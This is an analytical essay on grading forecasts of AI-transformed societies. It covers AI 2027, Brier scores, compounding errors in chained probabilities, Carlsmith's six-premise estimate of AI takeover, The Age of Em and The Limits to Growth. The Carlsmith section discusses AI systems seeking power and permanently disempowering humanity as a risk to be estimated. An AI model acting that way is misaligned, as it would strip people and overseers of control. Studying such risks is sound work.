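# How reliable are detailed forecasts of societies transformed by advanced AI?

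## What these forecasts claim and how a forecast is graded

A detailed forecast of an AI future predicts many linked features of a society changed by advanced artificial intelligence, such as what the systems can do, which companies own them, what happens to jobs and share prices, and how governments and the public react. Besides estimating the year in which AI will match human abilities, it describes the world around that year, sometimes month by month, and its later claims depend on its earlier ones. How much to believe such a forecast depends a good deal on how well similar ones did in the past, and therefore on how forecasts are graded.

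A well-known example shows how much one page can hold. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a story of the years from mid-2025 onward, with an invented company called OpenBrain standing in for whichever American firm leads the field. Their passage on late 2026 is three short paragraphs long. Taken apart, it contains at least these claims:

- AI systems can do everything that a computer science degree teaches.
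- OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than its previous one and pulls away from rivals who had almost caught up.
- The stock market rises 30% over 2026, led by OpenBrain, the chipmaker Nvidia and the firms that have made the best use of AI assistants.
- The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal.
- The US Department of Defense begins to contract with OpenBrain directly, though its bureaucracy slows the work.
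- Most people no longer expect the hype to blow over, and 10,000 of them protest against AI in Washington.

All of these claims are about the same date. Some include a number that a reader can look up, while others depend on how the reader interprets a word like "turmoil". The claims also depend on one another, since employers have little reason to stop hiring junior engineers if the AI cannot do the work.

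### Forecasts, scenarios and projections

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a statement that something will happen by a given date, ideally with a probability. A scenario is a connected story of how the future could unfold. A grader needs to know whether its author offers it as one possibility among several or as a best guess.

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published the essay "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" in February 2026. In Fortune's (2026) summary, AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers, unemployment passes 10% and the stock market falls 38%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called the essay a work of fiction and suggested that it had helped to cause that week's dip in share prices. If unemployment is low in 2028, it would be a little unfair to mark Citrini wrong, because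 its researchers imagined a case and did not say that they expected it. It is fair to grade Kokotajlo and his co-authors, because although they concede that they depict "one of many possible futures", they also call their story their best guess and give predictive accuracy as their goal.

In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and recommend that governments treat AI forecasts the same way. That seems right for planning, since a scenario with a 5% chance of coming true may well justify a contingency plan. But a scenario's usefulness for planning is not evidence that it will happen.

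A projection holds only if its inputs do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario with events and estimated that progress on the measurable items was about 65% of the depicted pace. If that pace continues, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which the scenario places within 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects slower progress because it thinks growth in computing power and research staff will slow, and adjusting for this moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If the pace changes for some other reason, neither range applies, but nobody has strictly been wrong. Projections are therefore hard to grade unless someone also forecasts the inputs.

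The most likely date also differs from the median date, and readers of AI 2027 confused the two often enough that its authors added a note in November 2025. At publication, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year, while their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because that is when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. The forecaster also thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will *not* happen in 2027, so a story that uses the most likely year uses a date the forecaster expects to be wrong.

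### Fixing what would count as true

Grading a forecast requires a rule for what would make it true, and that rule should be written before the outcome is known. For the stock market claim above, the grader has to specify which market counts and whether the 30% includes dividends. The usual choice would be the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which ended 2025 at 6,845.50 according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Closes Oct. 12 Lower, 2026 Price Return Reaches 14.05%* (2026). It was up 14% for the year by October 12. Then AI shares fell, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported a close of 7,297.07 on December 4, a gain of 6.6% for the year. The index would have to climb another 22% before New Year's Eve to make the claim true. Dividends added only about one and a half percentage points in 2025, so including them would not close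 the gap. Graded strictly, the claim is heading for a clear miss, although a generous grader could note that the market did go up.

The way an event is defined can change its forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two dates are 69 years apart, though many readers would think they referred to the same event.

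Deadlines and partial credit also make forecasts harder to grade. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report marked this a miss in 2019. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, so the same prediction with a four-year deadline would have been a hit. A later edition predicted that opposition to data centres would affect the 2026 elections. The opposition became a campaign issue, but the prediction also required an effect on the results, so the report graded it "partial".

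They graded two of their ten predictions from 2025 as hits, five as partials and three as misses. That is a score of 20% if only full hits count, 45% with half credit for partials, and 70% with full credit for partials. For all 69 predictions graded so far, the three figures are 48%, 57% and 67%.

### Baselines and the Brier score

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. To account for difficulty, a grader needs a baseline, a simple rule that the forecaster should beat to show any skill. The rule might be to predict that nothing will change, or that the current trend will continue. If a question has a fixed list of answers, the rule can be to guess at random, which is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and a third of the time on a question with three possible answers.

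The Brier score is the usual way to grade forecasts that give probabilities. Each forecast gives a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Here are three invented forecasts, next to a baseline that simply repeats how often such things have happened before.

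| Forecast | Forecaster's probability | Happened? | Squared gap | Baseline probability | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company releases a cheaper model | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| A parliament passes an AI law | 70% | No | 0.49 | 30% | 0.09 |
| A share index rises 30% in a year | 20% | No | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.18 | | 0.047 |

The forecaster's score of 0.18 is better than the coin-flipper's 0.25 but much worse than the baseline's 0.047. Nearly all of the forecaster's penalty comes from one bold answer on the AI law. If the parliament had passed the law, the forecaster and the baseline would have swapped scores exactly, which is a good reason to distrust any verdict based on three questions.

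The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.21 on that question (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Reporting 100% instead worsens the expected score to 0.30. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Counting hits doesn't reward honesty in this way, because a forecaster who is marked right for being on the correct side of 50% loses nothing by exaggerating.

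Press summaries often report that, say, 60% of someone's predictions came true, which leaves out how confident the forecaster was and how hard the questions were. If two people each make ten predictions and get six right, both get the same summary, even if their confidence was very different. Say the first assigned 60% to every prediction. Her confidence matched how often the events happened, so she was well calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.24. The second assigned 95% to every prediction and scores 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to each. As for difficulty, six out of ten is a poor result if such events normally happen nine times in ten, but an impressive one if they normally happen one time in twenty.

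Calibration alone does not make a forecast informative either. Someone who always gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing they didn't already know.

The State of AI Report defends its 48% by arguing that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark, because most of its calls concern unusual events, such as the collapse of one particular acquisition. That is probably right. But the report gives neither a confidence level for its calls nor a figure for how unusual the events were, so readers cannot turn the 48% into a measure of skill. The AI 2027 passage likewise gives no probability for the protest, the defence contract or the 30%.

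### Why old long-range forecasts teach so little

Checking old forecasts whose dates have passed may not solve these problems. Luke Muehlhauser tried it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, to learn how accurate forecasts tend to be when their horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns) is ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that he could learn little of value from the record, even after commissioning a new study of it, and gave seven reasons.

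The most basic problem is vague wording. Some old forecasts are clear enough for anyone to check, such as this one from 1972: "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000." The average for 2000 was about 370 parts per million, so the forecast was wrong as written, though not by much. A forecast from 1964 is harder to grade. It said that by 2000 automation would have moved on from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that beat people at chess and could do nothing else would count, and research into the year 2000 can't settle that. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so on one reading the forecast came true three years before its deadline, and on another it was decades too early.

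Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to grade if the data are missing. A forecast from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources for the true number, but neither had figures for 2000 itself, and people disagree about where a city ends.

Muehlhauser also describes gaps that make scoring impossible. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and when they expressed confidence at all they used words like "likely", which readers interpret very differently. Hardly anyone recorded what a baseline, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data, would have predicted at the time. Most forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, no one connected with the most famous long-range studies ever went back to grade them. Where one method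 did seem to beat another, there was usually no randomised experiment to show that the method was the cause.

Muehlhauser's last doubt is whether the research on forecasting applies to his colleagues' forecasts. The best-designed work he knew of, Philip Tetlock's tournaments for political experts, used carefully worded questions with fixed answers, many of them about regular events like elections. His colleagues were forecasting the results of grants, in a hurry and often with no past cases to count. Forecasters of an AI-transformed economy have even less precedent to draw on.

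Muehlhauser found that the records of past long-range forecasts were too poor to show whether such forecasting succeeds or fails. Later researchers have filled part of this gap, including Tetlock, who published results for his longer-range questions in 2023. The gap remains wide for AI, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Who grades, and which forecasts anyone remembers

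AI forecasters have started to publish grades of their own forecasts. This is better than never checking, but it introduces bias, because forecasters tend to give themselves credit for what they meant rather than what they wrote.

The AI Futures Project's grading shows how many choices a friendly grader can make, even while trying to be fair. Averaging by category, the group found progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would dominate the average. That reason is sensible, and to the group's credit the choice made the scenario look worse, but it was made after the results were in. Among the non-numerical predictions, the group admitted that one long description of how AI companies train their models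 was already true when the scenario came out. Another was that 2025 would bring no chatbot incident as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except for behaviour that users had deliberately prompted. The "MechaHitler" episode that year, involving xAI's chatbot Grok, was partly prompted and partly not, so the group left the prediction unresolved, though a hostile grader would have called it a miss.

An outside grader can correct some of this, but forgotten forecasts are harder to correct for. Muehlhauser noticed that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few old predictions that look prescient, while people who don't believe in it list a few that look silly, and neither list shows how such forecasts usually turn out. AI 2027 uses the first kind of evidence. It bases its credibility partly on "What 2026 Looks Like", an August 2021 blog post by Daniel Kokotajlo that anticipated limits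 on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though it adds that the post got many things wrong. The essay *Introducing AI 2027* goes further and says the post could be mistaken for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed.

Kokotajlo's 2021 post may well show skill, but people talk about it *because* it held up. Suppose a hundred people had each published a scenario that year, each with a 5% chance of looking prescient by luck alone. About five of them would, and the chance that at least one would is over 99%. Nobody knows how many such posts there were or how the others turned out. Grading a complete list of predictions, fixed before the outcomes are known, avoids this problem. The State of AI Report does this with its own predictions. By that standard, AI 2027 is better evidence of Kokotajlo's ability than the post that made him well known, because the people grading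 it now did not choose it for having come true.

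## How errors compound when assumptions are chained

A forecast made entirely of likely claims can still be unlikely as a whole. *AI 2027* makes at least six claims in its passage on late 2026. If each had an 80% chance and none affected the others, all six would come true only about a quarter of the time. Readers easily miss this because, as psychologists have found in experiments, added detail tends to make a story more believable. How the claims are related affects both how quickly the odds fall and how large the errors in a forecast's numbers are.

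### When every step has to hold

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second *given that the first has happened*. Extending this to *n* steps gives the chain rule, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ₋₁)

If the steps are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the others, their probabilities can simply be multiplied. Ten steps that are each 90% likely then have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of all holding. At 80% each, the chance is about 11%. For an even chance that all ten hold, each must be about 93% likely.

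Claims about an AI future are rarely independent, though. Suppose all ten claims depend partly on one condition, such as whether AI agents can work for days without supervision, and that this condition is equally likely to be true or false. If each claim has a 95% chance when the condition is true and a 65% chance when it is false, its overall chance is still 80%. But the chance that all ten hold is ½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.65¹⁰, or about 31%, which is nearly three times the figure for independent claims.

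A forecaster who updates properly after each claim comes true gets the same 31% from the chain rule. The first claim has an 80% chance. If it comes true, the hidden condition looks a little more likely, and the second claim's chance rises to 83%. The sixth claim's chance is 91% after five successes, and the tenth's is 94% after nine. Using 80% for all ten claims is wrong because the chain rule multiplies the chances of each claim given that all the earlier ones came true.

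A shared cause also makes it more likely that many claims fail together. If ten claims are independent and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that at least half fail is about 3%. With the hidden condition, it is about 12%. Ten correct claims that share a cause are much weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than ten correct claims that are unrelated, because the forecaster may have been right about only one thing.

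Dependence between events can also make a forecast less likely to come true. If AI severely disrupts the job market, voters may push their government to slow the AI companies down, and the earlier events in the forecast would then make the later ones less likely. In that case, even multiplying the events' probabilities as if they were independent overestimates the chance that they all happen.

### Multiplied quantities, growth rates and feedback

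Many forecasts chain numbers instead of yes-or-no claims. To predict the yearly revenue from AI agents, for example, a forecaster might multiply the number of client firms, the workers with access at each firm, the tasks per worker, the computing per task and the price of computing. Suppose the result is $100 billion and each of the five inputs is uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that each input's true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying between half and double its estimate.

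If the five errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. The combined uncertainty is a factor of 2 raised to the power √5, or about 4.7, and the same two-in-three range runs from $21 billion to $470 billion. If the errors are fully correlated, because someone too optimistic about one input is equally optimistic about all the others, none of them cancel. The factor is 2⁵, or 32, and the range runs from about $3 billion to $3.2 trillion. A shared cause therefore makes a product of estimates less precise, even though it makes a chain of claims more likely to all be true.

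The effect of an error in a forecast growth rate is small at first but compounds. If an economy grows at 10% a year instead of the forecast 5%, it is only 26% larger than expected after five years, which a reader could attribute to a few unusually good years. It is about 2.5 times as large as expected after 20 years and more than six times as large after 40. Early checks can therefore miss a large error in the growth rate.

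Feedback loops, in which a result flows back into its own cause, can magnify errors even more. *AI 2027* depends on one, since its AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In the simplest version, each unit of research progress leads to another *r* units through better tools, which lead to another *r*² units, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total comes to 1/(1 − *r*). So an *r* of 0.5 doubles the original gain, 0.8 multiplies it by five and 0.9 by ten. A forecaster who guesses 0.8 when the true value is 0.9 will therefore predict only half the correct total. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit until something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, stops it.

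Some loops reduce errors instead. If every unit of progress causes half a unit of resistance, say through higher electricity prices or stricter laws, the gain settles at two thirds of its original size, and errors in the original gain shrink by the same proportion. The worst case is probably a loop the forecaster left out. Widening the ranges on the five inputs above would not account for it, because it is not one of them.

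### The exact story and its broad conclusion

Suppose a story about mass unemployment in 2030 needs ten steps and has an 11% chance of happening exactly as told. The chance of mass unemployment that year could be much higher, because a different company might build the technology or a recession might cause some of the job losses. If mass unemployment has a 30% chance of happening even when the story is wrong at some step, its total probability is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.30, or about 38%. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the ten steps has therefore shown only that the story is unlikely, and an author can't defend the story's details by pointing out that unemployment could happen in other ways.

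*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes conjunctive models, which list conditions that must all be true, from disjunctive models, in which any one condition is enough. Splitting an event into more and more required steps can make its estimated probability too low. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which adding more and more alternative routes makes the estimate too high. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one works. But if all five depend on the same breakthrough, the chance could be as low as 20%.

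### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people should avoid multiplying the probabilities of stages altogether. His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning. Trump got through the first four. By Silver's estimates, he then had a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

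Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and identifies three errors in it. People multiply unconditional probabilities when they should multiply conditional ones, and even those who know this find it hard to imagine how much several surprises in a row would change their minds. They also forget that an event may happen without passing through every stage. Finally, they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look impossible. He estimates that the markets in early 2016 implied about 90% for one of Trump's remaining stages and 80% for the other, and anyone who had given those figures in advance would have sounded overconfident.

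A hidden cause explains the Trump case well. Suppose it was equally likely in 2015 that Trump was a very strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or a very weak one, with a 10% chance. He then has a 50% chance at each stage considered alone, as Silver wrote, but a 27% chance of surviving all six, instead of 2%. After four successes he is almost certainly the strong candidate, and his chance of surviving the last two is 81%, close to the market odds. These numbers are invented, and a single upset proves little because events with a 2% chance do happen. Yudkowsky also chose the example after Silver's forecast had started to look bad.

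His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work, which multiplied the probabilities of about 30 steps. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route far likelier than the rest, and that he would like to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. He did agree, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, that people can misuse it. One commenter thought Kaufman had still not adjusted the later probabilities enough to reflect success at the earlier steps. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful field, which should raise the odds of most of the later steps, though it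 could lower some. Another commenter, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting team that Philip Tetlock helped to lead, recalled that its best forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

That last recollection is only an anecdote, but it counts against a blanket ban on multiplying probabilities along a chain. The chain rule is true, and an author who refuses to use it still has to estimate the probability some other way. Yudkowsky's objection is more useful as a list of things to check, above all whether the estimates for later steps go up once the earlier steps are assumed to have succeeded.

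### A test case: Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) applied the method to the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He broke the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, conditional on the ones before it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave his own off-the-cuff numbers for the same six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021).

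| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Soares | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 100% | 85% |
| Building a version that will not seek power is much harder than building one that will, but looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 90% | 77% |
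| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% | 73% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 95% | 69% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% | 69% |

Carlsmith knew the danger of multiplying probabilities across premises and named three biases. Readers may not update enough on earlier premises, extra premises tend to lower the total, and the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Because of the third, he treated his 5% estimate as a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two. He also reworked the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If the number of premises had lowered his original estimate, the shorter version should have come out higher. This is a weak check, however, because by then he was used to thinking in six premises and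 already knew the answer he was comparing it with.

Soares argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will tend towards 50% on each, and so towards 1 in 2ⁿ overall for n steps, which is 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lay between the two, and Soares suspected that the format had produced it. The format had a modest effect on Soares's own estimate, which was 77% with three premises and 69% with six. But both figures are more than 60 points above Carlsmith's, and most of that gap comes from the two men's different beliefs about AI, with very little from the number of steps they used.

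A more interesting objection is that survival, too, can be made to depend on a chain of conditions. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, and humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares suggested that survival might instead need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem *and* a research community that takes the danger seriously. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving.

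Carlsmith replied that the answer then depends on whether survival really needs all three. He doubted that it does, because a careless research community could still solve an easy problem. Some arguments, he thought, have a "true conjunctiveness" that a good breakdown should show. For example, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you win the lottery, really does require several unlikely things to happen together. If a hidden cause links the premises, he would add that cause as a separate premise. For AI, he suggested very rapid progress or general incompetence in how governments and companies respond. But he saw little connection between how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, which limits how much shared causes can raise his total.

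Neither framing is neutral. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* summarises a discussion whose participants thought Carlsmith's framing leaned towards optimism, but who also rejected simply switching to the pessimistic one. It seems better to work through both and explain the difference.

Carlsmith's estimates show how unstable a product of six guesses can be. Using low and high values for the premises gave him answers from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising each of the first five premises by just 6 to 12 percentage points is enough to double the result. He still gave a "double-digit" probability in November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which explained his move to the AI company.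 However, that figure covered the destruction of humanity's future by AI in general and had no 2070 deadline.

He also had a doubt that changing the premises could not remove. The whole picture felt to him like one very specific way for things to go, and he suspected that such visions are usually wrong, often for reasons their authors never discussed.

### A whole society from one assumption: *The Age of Em*

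Carlsmith chained six premises to reach a single conclusion. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used one big assumption as the starting point for describing a whole civilisation. In *The Age of Em* (2016), engineers learn to scan an individual human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. This model, which Hanson calls an "em" (short for emulation), has the original person's memories and skills and can do the same job. Hanson also assumes that this happens before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. That order depends on intelligence being so complicated that people can copy it before they can understand it, which a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, *The Age of Em* (2016), identified as one of the most uncertain assumptions in the book.

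From there, Hanson mostly applies ordinary economics. An employer can copy its best engineer as often as it likes for the price of the hardware. Other employers do the same, and the copies compete until the wage barely covers the cost of running an em. Since nobody pays to run the second-best engineer, most ems are copies of a few exceptionally productive people.

Hanson derives the ems' cities from their speed. His typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, so a delay of one millisecond feels like a second. A signal takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back through optical fibre, so colleagues that far apart would wait what feels like a second for every reply. Ems that need to work together therefore crowd into a few dense, hot cities full of computers and cooling pipes.

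Social life follows from the ability to copy ems. A busy em can make a copy of itself for a single task, and the copy then ends or retires to a slower, cheaper speed. Copies of the same person form clans, which take over some of the roles of families and firms. Because factories can produce workers as fast as they produce computers, the economy doubles every month or so.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson claims expertise in his book on what would follow if cheap ems were the next huge social change, but less on how likely that is or how good the resulting world would be. The book's projections therefore depend on an assumption that is open to doubt. A reader who gives that assumption a 10% chance, and gives crowded cities a 60% chance if it holds, should give crowded em cities a 6% chance. Even if the urban economics were certain, that figure would rise only to 10%.

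Few reviewers checked each step in the chain. Hanson's round-up, *Age of Em Criticism*, includes a Guardian journalist who used the book to ask how a world without work would distribute resources, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who cared less about the book's official topic than about what it suggests about the present. The main exception was Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason. He granted the technology for the sake of argument but complained in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the reasoning from it was not very rigorous. He also thought Hanson relied on a premise he had never defended. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan wrote that the whole analysis tacitly treats ems as just as human as we are, and that a truly agnostic author would have spent about half the book on biological humans.

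Caplan wrote on the economics site Econlib (2016) that Hanson's claim of monthly economic doubling was extraordinary and that Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence it required. Annual growth depends heavily on the doubling time. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,100-fold in a year, while one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold.

Caplan's most striking objection itself relies on compounding. Hanson had said there was a reasonable hope that ems would leave biological humans alive and in possession of their property. In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan argued that em generations pass so quickly that even if each had only a 0.5% chance of seizing what humans own, the risk would be around 40% per human year. That implies about a hundred generations a year, and the arithmetic is correct (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 39%). But the calculation assumes that the risk in each generation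 is independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that em society is lawless, with a 5% risk per generation, and a 90% chance that it is stable, with no risk. The first generation still has a 0.5% chance of seizing everything, yet the risk over the year is only about 10%. Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and could say little about what would happen after the year or two that the em era he described would last.

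The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed a different assumption. His *Book Review* (2016) warmly recommended Hanson's book and, by Hanson's account, accepted nearly all of its main claims. But Alexander did not believe that ems would go on having love affairs and hobbies. He argued that competition fierce enough to drive wages down to the cost of electricity should also reward anyone who edits the ems to want only work. He expected firms to weaken the ems' sex drive almost at once and to end up with drugged, barely human cogs.

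Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human habits are. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help people form relationships that matter at work. He thought firms would repair and reuse the parts of the mind rather than throw them out. A reader answered that an edit that cut computing costs by 10% would let one em and its copies take over an industry, so people would have every reason to look for such edits. The reader's point seems stronger. Hanson may be right that breaks and friendships are productive, but his chapters on social life depend on useful edits staying hard to find for the whole era, despite that huge incentive.

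Ten years after Hanson's book came out, nobody has emulated a human brain, and the AI systems that companies sell learned from data. If such systems reach human level first, his starting assumption fails, and so do his predictions of clans and hot cities. His claim about wages could still hold, because it requires only workers that employers can copy cheaply, and software that learned from data would qualify too.

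## World simulation models: the record of The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) made a forecast similar in breadth to Hanson's in *The Age of Em*, but used equations where Hanson used prose. The team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built its forecast on a computer model called World3, which simulated population, industry, food, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the main run, growth ended in collapse well before 2100. The forecast can now be checked against more than fifty years of data.

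*The Limits to Growth* reported work done for the Club of Rome, an informal network of about seventy scientists, officials and industrialists, and sold millions of copies. Twenty years later, the economist William Nordhaus, one of the book's fiercest critics, attributed its eager audience to worries about population and pollution and, after 1973, to soaring oil prices and slowing growth (Nordhaus 1992).

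### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 is a system dynamics model, a simulation made of stocks, flows and feedback loops. Hayes (2012) compared the diagram of such a model to the plan of an oil refinery, in which pipes connect the tanks and the valves respond to the levels in other tanks. World3's main stocks are people, farmland, pollution, nonrenewable resources and capital (machines and buildings). About a hundred causal links connect them. The model has no countries, only one generalised resource and only one class of long-lived pollutant, so it can't simulate a particular country or resource, such as Brazil or copper.

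Growth in the model comes from two feedback loops. More people have more children, and more factories make more of the machines that go into new factories. But factories also use up ores and fuels, and miners take the richest deposits first, so each further tonne needs more equipment. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), by Graham Turner of Australia's national science agency, reports that extraction in the model takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half of the original resources are gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the resources are left.

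A simplified example shows why that is fatal. Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital, of which 7 wear out every year, and it builds one new unit a year for every 12 units not used in mining. With 5 units in mining, it builds 7.9 new units a year and grows. With 60 units in mining, it builds only 3.3, and its capital shrinks by almost 4% a year. Growth stops when mining takes 16 units. The resource doesn't change abruptly at that point, and most of the ore may still be in the ground.

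In World3, farming and health care decline as industry shrinks, because both have come to depend on industrial goods such as fertiliser, fuel and hospital equipment. The population keeps growing for a while after industry peaks, since the children of the boom years are still growing up and having families, but deaths rise and it eventually falls. This delay causes the population to overshoot the limits on its growth. If people responded at once, growth could level off smoothly, but in the model they respond late, after using up some of what they would need to live on.

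Meadows and colleagues assumed that in 1970 the world had enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, that supply lasts about 61 years, and doubling it adds only about 16 more. When the team doubled the resources in World3, industry grew larger before its growth stopped, and this time pollution caused the collapse by harming health and crops.

### What the authors claimed to predict

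Meadows and colleagues wrote that their graphs were predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". They left the vertical scales off on purpose and compared their aim to predicting that a ball thrown into the air will come down, without saying when or where. They wanted to know whether the world would level off, oscillate or collapse.

*The Limits to Growth* was much more confident about the shape of the curve. It predicted that if the present system did not change in any major way, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop" within a century, most probably in a sudden and uncontrollable decline. It presented its assumptions as, if anything, too optimistic, because they left out wars and epidemics. Events can contradict this forecast, but only if society carries on as before, and the deadline is far away.

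Many critics judged *The Limits to Growth* on a forecast it did not make. Turner found textbooks, newspapers and even a United Nations report repeating the false claim that the book had predicted collapse by 2000. In every scenario that Turner examined, the world economy was still growing in that year.

### The critics of the 1970s

Early critics argued about the model's equations because its forecasts could not yet be checked against events. They didn't have all of the equations either, because the full technical report came out two years after the popular book. Purvis pointed this out in a later review, also titled *The Limits to Growth*, and wrote that many early reactions owed more to prejudice than to a close look at the model.

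In "Measurement Without Data" (1973), Nordhaus criticized World3's predecessor, which Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, had described in *World Dynamics*. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from data and had left out technological progress and the way rising prices push people towards substitutes. He also objected that population in the model grew faster as living standards rose, while in real countries growth slows as people become rich. Forrester, Low and Mass replied in "The Debate on *World Dynamics*" (1974) that Nordhaus had taken one relationship out of the model, with everything else held fixed, and compared it with real countries, where everything else varies too.

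The population complaint carries less weight against World3, in which birth rates fall as industry develops, but the data complaint still partly applies. Meadows and colleagues admitted that they had almost no evidence on how global pollution affects life expectancy, so they drew several plausible curves, checked that the choice didn't change the model's overall behaviour and used a cautious one. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but it means that one of the two main causes of collapse is based on a guess. Still, in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus said the MIT team's real contribution was to make explicit and quantitative what people had until then grasped only as an impression.

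In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex argued that World3's results depended on a few pessimistic assumptions, above all about technology. Meadows and colleagues at MIT had tested technology mostly as single large improvements. In one run, recycling cut the need for new resources to a quarter from 1975 onwards. The Sussex group preferred to model improvements that continued year after year, which could postpone or prevent the collapse. The book included a reply by the MIT team.

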